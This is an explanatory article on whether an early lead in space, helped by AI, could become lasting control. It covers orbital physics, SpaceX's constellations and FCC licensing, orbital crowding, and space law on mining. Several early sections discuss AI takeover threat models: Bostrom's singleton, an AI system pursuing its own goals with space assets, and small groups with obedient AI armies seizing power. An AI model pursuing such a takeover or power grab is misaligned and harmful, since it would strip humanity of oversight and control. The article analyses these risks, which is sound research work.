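# First-mover advantage in space expansion by AI-directed actors

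## What does it mean to be first in space, and why would AI matter?

First-mover advantage in space expansion is the benefit that a state, company or other actor would gain by reaching and using space before its rivals. Researchers who study advanced AI are interested in it because of the claim that an actor whose AI lets it expand beyond the Earth slightly sooner than everyone else could turn this short lead into lasting control of orbits, the Moon, the asteroids or the Sun's energy. People who make this claim often treat three assertions as one, though each could be true without the next: being early gives an advantage, the advantage is large, and it lasts.

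A head start is a lead in time, and it may bring no benefit. Someone with a numbered cinema ticket gets the same seat even if they arrive an hour early. A first-mover advantage is a benefit that comes from acting earlier, beyond what the same effort would bring later. The first family on the beach gets the spot by the water, while a family that makes the same trip at noon does not. That advantage is temporary, because anyone can take the spot the next morning. Lock-in means that a state of affairs, here control of resources, has become very hard for anyone to reverse. The side of the road on which a country drives is locked in because every car, junction and habit now depends on it. Even lock-in need not leave anyone in charge, since nobody owns that side of the road.

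Usage of "first-mover advantage" varies. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study of two rival economies with advanced AI, Sytsma (2026) uses the term for a temporary lead, as opposed to one that reinforces itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance. Sytsma warns that a government will overreact if it mistakes a temporary lead for a permanent one, and will act too late if it makes the opposite mistake. The study does not model space, but the warning applies there too.

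The first space race is the obvious historical test, and the early leader lost it. As the Belfer Center recounts in *The New Space Race*, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik 1, in October 1957, and the United States followed within months. The Soviets led again in 1961, when Yuri Gagarin became the first human in orbit, but Americans walked on the Moon before the decade ended. This is good evidence that a lead in skill can vanish. But Sputnik did little more than broadcast a beep and took up nothing the Americans wanted, so the episode is poor evidence about races in which the first to arrive takes something and keeps it. The current contest for the Moon's south pole, which probably has water ice, is closer to that kind of race. NASA plans a landing in early 2028 and China a base by the mid-2030s, and the Belfer Center thinks that arriving first could bring influence over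 who gets access later.

### Orbits, energy and delay

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground, where most satellites are. A satellite there travels at about 7.8 km per second and circles the planet in roughly 90 minutes, according to the European Space Agency's *Types of orbits* (2020). Its sideways speed keeps it up, because the ground curves away beneath it as fast as it falls. If it slowed to stay above one city, it would come down. Keeping a satellite always overhead in low orbit therefore requires a constellation, a fleet spaced so that one satellite arrives as another leaves.

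Satellites in higher orbits move more slowly and take longer to circle the Earth. At 35,786 km above the equator, an orbit takes exactly as long as one rotation of the Earth, so a satellite there stays above the same point. This is called geostationary orbit, and three satellites in it can cover nearly the whole planet. Cislunar space is the region between the Earth and the Moon, including orbits around the Moon. The Moon is about ten times as far from the Earth as geostationary orbit is.

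Low orbit is not far away. The International Space Station is some 400 km up, about the distance from Houston to Dallas. What makes orbit hard to reach is energy, as the astronaut Don Pettit explained from aboard the station in Smithsonian magazine's *The Tyranny (and Power) of Rocket Travel*: every kilogram up there carries about 32 megajoules, seven times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. A rocket has to supply this while also lifting the fuel it has not yet burned. The rocket equation gives the price:

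Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the gain in speed, vₑ is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass at take-off and m₁ is the mass left once the propellant is used up. Reaching low Earth orbit takes a Δv of roughly 9 km per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 4 km per second, m₀ has to be about 9.5 times m₁, so nearly 90% of the take-off mass is propellant. Pettit's *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation* gives a range of 85 to 90%, with less than 2% left for useful payload. Escaping the Moon's gravity from its surface takes only about 2.4 km per second, so at the same exhaust speed m₀ has to be only 1.8 times m₁.

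Pettit concludes that outposts will never thrive if they have to bring everything from Earth, and that bulk materials such as fuel and cement should come from local sources. Much of the case for a lasting first-mover advantage relies on an extreme version of this idea, called self-sustaining off-Earth industry, in which machines beyond Earth can repair, power and multiply themselves without supplies from Earth. Nobody has built any. Its first owner would no longer have to launch every kilogram from Earth, while rivals still would, but a rival could remove the same burden by launching a single working starter set of these machines.

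Distance also delays communication between machines and their operators. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. A person on Earth could drive a digger on the Moon, though clumsily. A digger on Mars might hit a rock twenty minutes before the driver tried to steer around it.

### What AI would change

The least speculative role for AI in space is operating machines autonomously far from Earth. The Perseverance rover on Mars already classifies terrain and charts routes with minimal help from the ground, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *OuterSpace and AI*. Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* describes onboard processing as critical where delays run from minutes to hours. Mining and construction would be harder than charting a route. The German Marshall Fund's *Powering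 the Next Space Age* discusses the possibility that AI could let separately launched modules assemble themselves into telescopes, refuelling stations and even factories. It places an economy spanning the Earth and the Moon around mid-century, but says experts disagree about when the key capabilities will mature.

Machines also need no air, food or way home, but robotic probes have already had this benefit since the 1950s. AI could add the judgement that difficult missions have relied on astronauts or a large control room to provide.

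AI could also speed up design. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They expect faster gains where reasoning and simulation are enough, and slower gains where experiments are expensive. Rocket engines and asteroid drills fall in between, since engineers can simulate a great deal but still have to break some hardware in tests. Faster design could be followed by an industrial explosion, which is very fast growth of physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. How much that would widen a small lead depends on the model of growth.

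AI would also change the politics of a space programme, and this change gets the least attention. If machines do the designing, building and guarding, the programme needs the consent of far fewer people. Apollo used more than 4% of the US federal budget in 1965 and employed more than 400,000 people directly or indirectly, by the Belfer Center's count. Any of them could resign, leak or object, and Congress could cut off funding. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators depend on supporters who can desert them, and that a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would end this dependence. Their point is about states in general, but it applies just as well to a space programme.

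### Three kinds of actor

An AI-directed actor is a state, company or faction that uses AI to plan and run most of its space activity, or an AI system acting on its own goals. The most familiar case is a government or firm that uses AI as a very good tool. It has voters or shareholders, laws to follow, staff with their own views, and property on Earth that others can reach.

A small group in command of obedient AI might have the capability of a state without a state's internal checks. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a company at the technological frontier could quickly build an automated military force from scratch. They also expect AI-assisted human attempts to seize power to become feasible before attempts by AI systems alone, because the task is easier for AI when it is helping willing humans who already hold some power.

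An AI system with its own goals would have no electorate and perhaps no homeland, which strongly affects whether threats or treaties could restrain it. *AI takeover using space assets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this case separately from that of the small group. It describes satellites mainly as multipliers of other kinds of force, useful for intelligence, coercion, and disrupting navigation and communications, but limited on their own.

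AI could be very capable without being a single actor. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace observed that AI could outperform the rest of humanity combined and still not dominate anything, because different people might control different copies of it. Grace thought this was the usual outcome for new technologies. If every space agency had excellent AI, there would be many actors, and possibly none would have a large lead.

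### Where the question came from

Bostrom, a philosopher, supplied much of the vocabulary. In *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, he asked whether a single AI project might come to dictate the future. It would need what he called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The holder could then form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency able to solve all major problems of global coordination. In the historical cases he looked at, the front-runner was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. He argued that such a lead might be enough if AI capability took off fast.

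Bostrom's earlier essay *The future of humanity* suggested that machine intelligence would make space colonization economical, using probes that land on a planet, build a manufacturing base and launch more probes, and that a race could follow. In *Superintelligence*, space is the reward for a race already won on Earth, because the agent Bostrom considers is a singleton, which by definition has no opponents. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 8*, even present human intelligence would be enough for a patient, internally united singleton to take over much of the accessible universe.

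Many people doubted that a small group would come to dominate the world with a new technology. In a note that Grace published with her summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that technologies usually spread before that can happen. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he found conceivable but unlikely.

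In their discussion of space governance, MacAskill and Moorhouse reverse Bostrom's order by treating space as a way of winning. This partly answers Christiano, because the leader only has to reach unclaimed resources first and need not outproduce everyone at the start. They argue that countries with a temporary technological lead have often made it last by seizing land. Russia, helped by better weapons, grew about 50-fold in territory between the mid-1500s and 1900, and still draws power from that land. Space offers much more, because the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and materials that are scarce here are far more abundant on asteroids, moons and other planets. A country or company that took these resources first could come to dominate the others without fighting them or even making them poorer in absolute terms.

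That last feature makes the scenario difficult for rivals, who might never see an attack they could respond to. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse favour making exclusive grabs clearly illegal under international law, so that other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. Writing in March 2025, they expected major new agreements on space by around 2027. They noted that the last significant one had stood effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years, so rules made now might still be in force when AI transforms the economy.

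The Russian example is weaker evidence than MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. Spain and Britain also used technical superiority to gain enormous territories, then lost nearly all of them, so the record supports a first-mover advantage much better than it supports lock-in. Land also yields food and taxes soon after conquest, whereas an asteroid yields nothing until someone has built the industry to use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse present the grab as a possibility and don't assign it a probability.

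### Three prizes

The stakes depend on which part of space the early actor gets. Earth orbit is the smallest prize and would bring little new matter or energy, but it is the only one with large practical value today. Satellites carry navigation, communications, weather data and the timing signals that financial networks rely on, so controlling orbit would give an actor leverage over people on the ground.

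The solar system would bring both. The usual image is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Even a small part of one would matter, since a swarm that caught a millionth of the Sun's output would collect about 2,000 times the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Bostrom had a related structure in mind, a sphere of collectors powering computers, in the passage of *Superintelligence* reproduced in *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*.

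Other stars are by far the largest prize. MacAskill and Moorhouse count about 10 billion reachable galaxies with around 100 billion stars each. They calculate that the theoretical minimum energy needed to bring 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. A real launcher would need more, as would any probe that had to slow down on arrival. The probes would carry only information and enough machinery to start building, with no people aboard. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think a settled star system would be comparatively easy to defend. If so, the first allocation of stars could stay fixed indefinitely.

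Estimates of which prize would decide the contest are guesswork. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, another forum post, gives one person's subjective odds that each stage will settle the long-term future: about 70% for control of the Earth, about 30% for the contest for the Sun's energy, and next to nothing for the race to the stars. A commenter doubted that the solar stage adds much, because Earth has so much room for growth that one actor might gain a decisive lead without going to space.

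## Who leads in orbit today, and can the leader shut others out by filling it?

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, puts far more into orbit than any other company or country. In 2025, the last full year, it launched its Falcon 9 rocket about 165 times, roughly half of all orbital launches in the world. China came second with about 90. SpaceX's share by mass was even larger, at more than 80% of everything that reached orbit. Most of that was hardware for Starlink, its own satellite internet service. SpaceX had more than 11,000 satellites in orbit in late November 2026, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). That is about two-thirds of all working satellites.

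A dominant share of launches doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union made about 100 of the world's roughly 120 orbital launches a year, a larger share than SpaceX has now, but by the mid-1990s the United States had overtaken Russia. The comparison with SpaceX is loose, because the Soviet state collapsed in between.

SpaceX's lead comes mostly from reuse. The Falcon 9's first stage lands and flies again, which lets the company launch every two or three days. Rivals are trying to copy this. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, landed the booster of its large New Glenn rocket in November 2025. In May 2026, a New Glenn exploded during a ground test and wrecked the company's only launch pad (The Next Web, *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment*, 2026). China's first two attempts to land an orbital booster, both in December 2025, failed, although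 both rockets reached orbit.

China also has two constellations meant to compete with Starlink. Guowang is a state project for about 13,000 satellites, and Qianfan, backed by the city of Shanghai, may grow to about 15,000. At the end of 2025, each had between 100 and 200 satellites in orbit.

Regulators everywhere have authorized far more satellites than operators have launched, so the authorized totals reflect plans rather than satellites in orbit. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites because they use radio. In January 2026 the FCC raised the number of second-generation Starlink satellites that SpaceX may launch to 15,000. It put off a decision on another 14,988, including those meant to fly above 600 km, according to Advanced Television's *FCC approves extra 7,500 Starlink satellites* (2026). In October it approved 15,000 more in very low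 orbits to connect directly to phones and other devices, according to SatNews' *FCC Grants SpaceX Approval* (2026).

### How much of this AI directs

Starlink satellites avoid collisions largely without human help. Software compares predicted paths and moves a satellite when the calculated risk passes a threshold, without anyone approving the manoeuvre. The constellation made about 145,000 such manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, or around 800 a day, which is more than a control room could do by hand. But the system is fairly traditional automation, because its core is orbital mechanics and a rule about acceptable risk.

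Machine learning is more established in processing data on board satellites. In 2020 the European Space Agency launched Φ-sat-1, a small satellite with a neural network that discarded cloudy pictures before the satellite sent the rest to Earth. In May 2025 China launched the first 12 satellites of a planned computing constellation of 2,800. That November the American start-up Starcloud launched an Nvidia data-centre chip and ran a language model on it.

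In all these cases people still decided what to launch, where to put it and why. No known operator yet fits the definition of an AI-directed actor. The AI-related projects in orbit that now attract the most money are meant to serve AI rather than be directed by it.

### A million data centres

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to place up to one million data-centre satellites in low Earth orbit. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes satellites flying between 500 and 2,000 km up, in layers no more than 50 km thick. Some would follow orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, and others would follow sun-synchronous orbits, which turn slowly during the year to keep the same angle to the Sun. A satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night is in sunlight almost all the time.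 Lasers would connect the satellites to each other and to Starlink, which would pass the traffic to the ground.

SpaceX described the plan as a "first step" towards a civilization that can harness the Sun's full power, the ambition behind a Dyson swarm. Even if each satellite produced a megawatt, a million of them would supply less than one part in 300 trillion of the Sun's output. The more immediate purpose is to run AI. Days after filing, SpaceX merged with xAI, Musk's AI company, so one firm now builds the rockets, the satellites and the AI models the satellites could run.

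Competitors objected to the plan. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which argues sharply against them, is the only source used here for their case. Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink called Amazon Leo, argued that the plan was speculative and anticompetitive, and that it would put a "wall of satellites" in the way of other launches. Viasat, an established satellite operator, warned of radio interference and congestion. Blue Origin wanted the licence to state that it conveyed no right to any particular orbital shell. NASA asked for details of orbits and schedules to plan its own launches, and astronomers worried about bright satellites and radio noise.

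SpaceX replied that Amazon could not coherently call the constellation both unlikely to exist and a threat to competition. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an unused licence can still obstruct other operators. Its other replies were better. It said that the radio links were only a backup for the lasers, that it sought "no exclusive use of any spectrum or orbital resources", and that it had launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites without seriously narrowing anyone's launch windows. It also promised to start with far fewer satellites than the maximum and monitor their effects on the atmosphere before adding more.

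The FCC approved the constellation, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists the conditions. The satellites must stay between 500 and 1,002 km, about a third of the altitude range SpaceX requested. They may use radio only for backup and emergency control, with no protection from other operators' interference. The FCC deferred a request to dispose of some satellites by means other than burning them up in the atmosphere. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the FCC declined to weigh the effects on astronomy and the environment, which it considers outside its jurisdiction.

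No Starmind satellite is operating, as EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) points out, and the first isn't due until November 2033.

### Would orbital data centres be worth building?

The case for orbital data centres begins with electricity. Data centres on the ground compete for power, land and grid connections, and local people often oppose them. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, presents Starmind as a way around these physical and regulatory limits. In the right orbit, a solar panel works nearly around the clock, with no clouds and little need for batteries. SpaceX also says that orbital data centres use no cooling water, and it expects Starship, its giant reusable rocket, to carry millions of tons a year.

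Cooling is the usual objection. Space is cold, but a vacuum is an excellent insulator, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A panel at 60°C radiates at most about 700 watts per square metre from each face, so getting rid of 100 kilowatts, enough for a few racks of AI chips, takes at least 70 square metres of two-sided radiator. Collecting 100 kilowatts takes more area, some 300 square metres of solar panel, because sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre and good cells convert perhaps a quarter of it. Szondy gives the size of a Starmind satellite as 70 to 75 metres, so these areas are large but plausible.

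The harder problem is cost, especially the cost of launching so much hardware. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites in early 2027 under Project Suncatcher. Its researchers estimated in 2025 that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram before launching and running an orbital data centre cost about as much as the energy for one on the ground. Prices were then well over $1,000 a kilogram. Radiation also damages chips in orbit, and there are no technicians on site to replace broken ones.

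SpaceX has to have half of Starmind's satellites in orbit by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040. Launching the second half in those two years would take nearly 700 satellites a day. At that rate, SpaceX would launch as many satellites every 16 days as it now has in orbit. A photograph in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) shows that Starship, the rocket that would have to launch them, was still making test flights in November 2026.

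After 2040, SpaceX would still have to launch 200,000 satellites a year to keep a million working, assuming each lasted five years, which is about the design life of a Starlink satellite.

SpaceX is also expanding on the ground, where Musk has said it could add about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2027, EconoTimes reported. Matching that in orbit would take 100,000 satellites at 100 kilowatts each, which is the number Starmind has to reach by 2035. The figure of a million satellites is best understood as a ceiling. SpaceX originally sought 42,000 Starlinks and now has about a quarter of that number in orbit, which was enough to make it dominant.

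Smith cites a list of nine companies planning orbital data centres, kept by the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space. Five are American and need FCC approval, which so far only SpaceX has. Newsweek names Orbital as one of the hopefuls. SpaceX's approval gives it a head start, but whether that is an advantage depends on what the approval lets it keep from the others.

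### What an early filer gains

Two regulatory systems, one international and one national, determine which satellite operators have to give way to others. Both mainly concern radio. If two satellites transmit on the same frequency towards the same antenna, the receiver may not be able to separate their signals, so one operator has to yield.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, keeps the international queue for satellite frequencies. Companies cannot file with it directly, so governments file for them. Suppose country A files plans for a constellation in January and country B files plans for the same frequencies in June. B must then coordinate with A, either by showing that its satellites won't cause unacceptable interference or by negotiating terms. A has no matching duty towards B, so it can design its system as it likes. It also has the stronger position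 in any negotiation, because B needs an agreement more than A does.

Filing for satellites costs very little compared with building them, so governments file for very large numbers. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 in 2021. In December 2025 Chinese organizations filed for about 200,000, most of them in two constellations of 96,714 each. If the queue had no other rule, the country that filed for the most satellites would have the advantage.

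The other rule sets deadlines. An operator has seven years from filing to get a first satellite working in its planned orbit. Since 2019 the ITU has also required large constellations to reach 10%, 50% and 100% of their planned size in stages, and it cuts back the rights of those that fall behind. The FCC's usual schedule runs from the date of the licence and is faster, but for Starmind the FCC chose a slower one with the same intervals as the ITU's.

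| Deadline, in years | First satellite | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU, from filing | 7 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| FCC's ordinary rule, from licence | none | none | 6 | 9 |
| FCC's terms for Starmind, from licence | 7 | 9 | 12 | 14 |

The FCC also softens the first-come principle by using processing rounds. When one company applies for a band, the FCC can invite others to apply by a set date, and it gives everyone in that round equal standing. A company that applies six months after the first may therefore lose nothing if it meets the deadline. According to SpaceX's own filing, the main purpose of these rounds is to prevent one applicant from unreasonably keeping other operators out. Companies in later rounds have to protect those in earlier ones, but under sharing rules the FCC adopted in 2023, this duty ends ten years after the first licence in the later round.

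### How an early filer can lose it

Amazon's case shows how an operator can lose priority by deploying too slowly. It won its licence in July 2020, in the first processing round for its main frequency bands, and needed 1,616 working satellites by 30 July 2026. According to the FCC's *Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026), Amazon had launched 180 when it asked for two more years in January, and expected to have about 700 by the deadline. It blamed a shortage of rockets.

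Under the ordinary rule, an operator that misses this deadline forfeits a financial bond, and its licence then covers only the satellites in orbit on that date. With 700 satellites in orbit, Amazon would have lost the right to launch about 2,500 more. SpaceX instead proposed moving the unlaunched satellites to a new processing round, which would have sent them to the back of the queue.

The FCC chose something milder in June. Amazon kept its full licence and its final deadline of July 2029. But missing the July 2026 target would still cost it the bond, and satellites launched after that date would temporarily lose their priority. According to GeekWire, this means Amazon has to make sure the newer satellites don't interfere with other constellations, including Starlink. Amazon can regain priority in March 2028, or earlier if it reaches the halfway mark. It can also regain priority in October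 2027 if it proves it has built the hardware and secured the launches.

So the early filer kept most of its position after missing its target by more than half. I think the FCC's stated desire for a second large competitor explains this better than the idea that early rights are hard to lose. A regulator with that aim will protect a slow incumbent from a fast one, and it could equally protect a newcomer from both.

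Early rights can also weaken when the rules change. Strict limits on the power that lower constellations may beam down had long protected geostationary operators. In January the FCC called those limits outdated and supported removing them, Advanced Television reported. A latecomer with enough money can also buy a company that holds earlier rights. Amazon, for example, has applied to take over Globalstar, an older satellite company with its own frequencies.

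Starmind gains almost nothing from this system. SpaceX asked the FCC to exempt it from the processing round, the deadlines and the bond. In return, it offered to give up protection from interference, arguing that a user without protection cannot keep anyone out. Amazon called the request speculative warehousing, meaning that SpaceX would be holding a resource it might never use. The FCC imposed deadlines despite SpaceX's request.

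But the argument about interference applies only to radio. A constellation that communicates by laser hardly needs a place in the queue for radio frequencies, though it still takes up physical space. Neither the ITU nor the FCC allocates altitudes in low orbit the way the ITU coordinates positions in geostationary orbit. When Blue Origin asked the FCC to state in the licence that SpaceX had no right to particular shells, SpaceX dismissed the point as a truism. No state may claim sovereignty over an orbit either, so a leader who wanted to keep others out would have to physically occupy the space.

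### How many satellites fit?

SpaceX told the FCC that its million satellites would fill only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km in altitude, leaving capacity for several competing systems of similar size. The arithmetic is correct. SpaceX's sample layout has 1,544 circular tracks, each holding a line of satellites. A tube one kilometre wide around every track would give a total volume of about 55 million cubic kilometres, out of 1.1 trillion in that altitude range.

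The share of space that satellites fill is a poor measure of crowding, though, because crowding depends on how often their paths cross. Cars cover a tiny share of a city's area but often need the same junction at the same time. Satellites at the same height in differently tilted orbits cross each other's tracks twice on every lap, at relative speeds of around 10 km per second.

A better measure is how often a satellite would come close to another. If the satellites were scattered at random, like molecules in a gas, the expected number of close passes would be

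passes = n × πr² × v × t

where n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, r is the distance that counts as close, v is the typical relative speed and t is the time. SpaceX's sample layout puts about 495,000 satellites between 686 and 744 km. That is one for every 74,000 cubic kilometres, which sounds roomy. But with r at one kilometre and v at 10 km per second, a newcomer that drifted through this band without coordinating would have about 37 close passes a day.

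Most passes at that distance would be harmless, and real constellations are much more orderly than a gas. SpaceX would space its shells one to two kilometres apart so that its own satellites rarely risked hitting each other. The estimate applies to an outside satellite that ignores this spacing, but it still explains how satellites can take up 0.005% of the volume and cause a serious traffic problem.

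By the same formula, if a newcomer has 1,000 satellites in the band, each of them has 37 close passes a day with the leader's satellites. Each of the leader's has one with the newcomer's only about every two weeks, because the same encounters are spread over 495,000 satellites. If the newcomer has to dodge, it needs more fuel and better tracking, its service is interrupted more often, and its satellites wear out sooner. The burden per satellite is trivial if the leader dodges instead.

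No binding international rule determines which operator should move its satellite to avoid a collision. SpaceX says that it has shifted its own satellites to make Amazon's launches safer, that it manoeuvres even when the risk of collision is extremely low, and that it publishes predicted positions about once an hour. These practices are considerate but voluntary. A leader that stopped sharing its positions could make the same altitudes much more expensive for everyone else to use without breaching any radio-frequency licence.

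Estimates of the maximum number of satellites depend on which limit is considered. SpaceX's layout uses about 114 km of altitude for a million satellites, so the geometric limit between 500 and 2,000 km is 13 such systems, or 13 million satellites, all perfectly controlled. The limit set by manoeuvring is lower because the number of possible encounters grows with the square of the number of satellites, so doubling the traffic at one altitude gives four times as many pairs to keep apart. The limit set by failures is probably lower still, since a dead satellite can't dodge, and enough collisions could set off runaway growth of debris. None of these limits is fixed. Better control software would raise the manoeuvring limit a good deal, so AI could enlarge the orbital capacity that people are competing for.

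### Does filling an orbit exclude latecomers?

The leader could nearly fill some of the most desirable tracks. Each altitude has one narrow track along the line between day and night, and SpaceX's sample layout puts more than 11,000 satellites on a single such track. They would fly about 4 km, or half a second, apart, which is too close for a rival to sensibly fit its own satellites between them. The rival would have to use another track a little higher or lower. At SpaceX's vertical spacing, nearly 900 tracks would fit between 500 and 2,000 km, and the layout uses 44. Radiation gets worse with height, and lower tracks spend more time in the Earth's shadow during part of the year, so a latecomer would get a worse track, though probably not a useless one.

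Crossing the crowded band is easier than staying in it. A rocket that crossed in a minute would have about a one in forty chance of coming within a kilometre of a satellite, even without choosing its timing, and it could lower that chance by using the satellites' published positions to time its crossing. Amazon's wall therefore looks passable for rockets. Satellites that climb slowly under their own electric thrusters might spend four days in the band and make about 150 passes that close. Their operators would need either the leader's cooperation or a rocket that dropped them off higher up, which means less cargo per launch.

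Amazon's behaviour suggests that it expects to bear these burdens but not to be shut out of occupied orbits. In July 2026 it applied for 5,105 more satellites between 510 and 580 km, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing Application of Amazon Leo* (2026), although SpaceX has operated thousands of Starlink satellites at those heights. Both companies have wanted room kept clear when it suited their plans. Amazon had earlier pressed the FCC to keep Starlink at or below 580 km, away from most of Amazon's own planned orbits, as SpaceX often points out.

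An operator also has to keep replacing its satellites to hold its place in orbit. The Russian land grab that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite needed garrisons, but the land itself lasted. A satellite at 500 km falls back to Earth within years once it stops boosting itself, and its electronics age at any altitude. If an operator lost its rockets or its revenue, its working constellation would dwindle within about five years. Dead satellites near 1,000 km would stay in orbit for centuries, but they would obstruct their owner as much as anyone else.

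SpaceX could delay rivals more effectively by refusing to launch their satellites, or by launching its own first, than by crowding any orbit. Amazon bought launches on five kinds of rocket, including SpaceX's Falcon 9, so it depends partly on its main competitor to catch up with it. The New Glenn explosion left Amazon with even fewer alternatives. Withholding or delaying launches would work against companies that have to buy them, until Blue Origin or another provider had spare capacity. It wouldn't affect China, which builds its own rockets and doesn't need the FCC's permission to launch them.

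## What does space law let the first arrival keep?

The main rules that bind both the United States and China in space come from the 1967 Outer Space Treaty (United Nations, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*). By March 2023, 112 countries had ratified it, including all the spacefaring ones, according to *The Artemis Accords* (Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy, 2023). Under the treaty, an early arrival keeps its machines but cannot own the ground beneath them. Countries disagree about much else, including rights to the ice those machines dig up and to the area they need to work in.

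### What the treaty grants and withholds

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes space free for all states to explore and use, and guarantees free access to every area of the Moon and other celestial bodies. Latecomers therefore need no permission from whoever got there first. The article also requires that the use of space benefit all countries, but it does not set a share that anyone must hand over.

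Under the rule of non-appropriation in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, no state may acquire any part of space by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Long and undisputed occupation has often turned into legal title on Earth, but a state could run a mine on the Moon for a century and be no closer to owning the site. On paper, at least, this rules out gaining territory by occupying it, as Russia did in Siberia.

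Because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty refers to "national" appropriation, some people have argued that individuals and companies may claim land that states may not. Dennis Hope, an American, has sold plots on the Moon since 1980 on roughly this theory. But a title to land is worth little unless some state will enforce it, and a state that enforced a lunar title would be appropriating the land.

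Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction everywhere in space. On celestial bodies it also bans military bases, fortifications, weapons tests and manoeuvres, though soldiers may do peaceful work there. These stricter rules don't apply in open space, so the treaty lets an early actor put conventional weapons in orbit around the Moon but doesn't let it build a fort on the surface.

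Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it, and the owner still owns it after it lands. This holds even if the object stops working, so a newcomer has no right to clear away a dead lander from a good site. Leaving hardware at a site is therefore a legally protected way to take up room there.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" to each other's interests. A state that expects its project to cause harmful interference must consult the others first, and a state that fears interference may ask for consultations, though neither has a veto. The duty applies equally to all states, but it helps whoever is already at work because newcomers have to plan around existing activities, as late filers for radio frequencies do.

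Article XII opens every station and vehicle on a celestial body to representatives of other parties, after reasonable notice. A visit could reveal a secret weapons plant on the Moon, but the article doesn't apply to anything in orbit. Visits are also "on a basis of reciprocity", so it's unclear what a country with no station of its own could demand.

Any party can leave the treaty by giving a year's notice under Article XVI. It can also stay and reject tighter rules, because amendments bind only the states that accept them. Many lawyers think non-appropriation has also become customary law, in which case it would still bind a state that left. A leader would also have a selfish reason to stay, since its machines would benefit most from the treaty's protection of property.

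### Who owns ice once someone has dug it up?

The treaty does not mention mining. The United States has long held that a miner may own what it extracts. In April 2026 its delegate told the UN's legal subcommittee on space that Article II does not limit ownership of resources "removed from their place", according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space* records. Congress put this view into law in 2015. Under that law, an American who commercially recovers a space resource may "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" it, subject to the country's international obligations. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Brazil's recent space law also allows for mining, but Brazil told the subcommittee that it would not regulate the details until there was broad international agreement.

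Supporters of ownership often compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns the fish it catches even though no country owns the ocean. They can also point to the right to "use" space in Article I. The main uses of lunar ice, such as drinking it or turning it into rocket fuel, consume it, so a right to use the ice would mean little without a right to take possession of it. Past practice supports them too. The United States and the Soviet Union both brought back lunar rock and soil and treated it as their own, and in 1993 Sotheby's auctioned a few of the Soviet grains.

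Opponents can compare space resources to deep-seabed minerals instead of fish. An international authority controls mining on the deep seabed under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and Greece has suggested this as one model for space, according to another United Nations transcript from the same session. Ice is more like seabed minerals than fish because it doesn't move or reproduce. A company that digs all the ice out of a crater takes the only thing most visitors would have come for, even though nobody owns the crater. Colombia warned the subcommittee about this kind of "de facto appropriation" by the most capable actors. Russia argued that resources are part of outer space, so non-appropriation applies to them as well. Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy add that a freedom to explore and use space may not include commercial exploitation.

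The American reading is stronger for modest amounts, because it fits the word "use" and the way states have treated samples for half a century. It gets weaker as the miner's share of a deposit grows. The sale of a few grains of soil is weak precedent for letting a company empty a crater, and nobody has agreed on the share at which use becomes appropriation.

The American reading also rewards speed. If ownership begins when ice leaves the ground, the fastest digger gets the most. Early American oil law similarly gave oil to whoever pumped it up, even if it had flowed from under a neighbour's land, so neighbours drilled as fast as they could and wasted a great deal of it. Under such a rule, an actor whose robots could build more robots could turn a lead of a few years into permanent ownership of most of a deposit without claiming territory.

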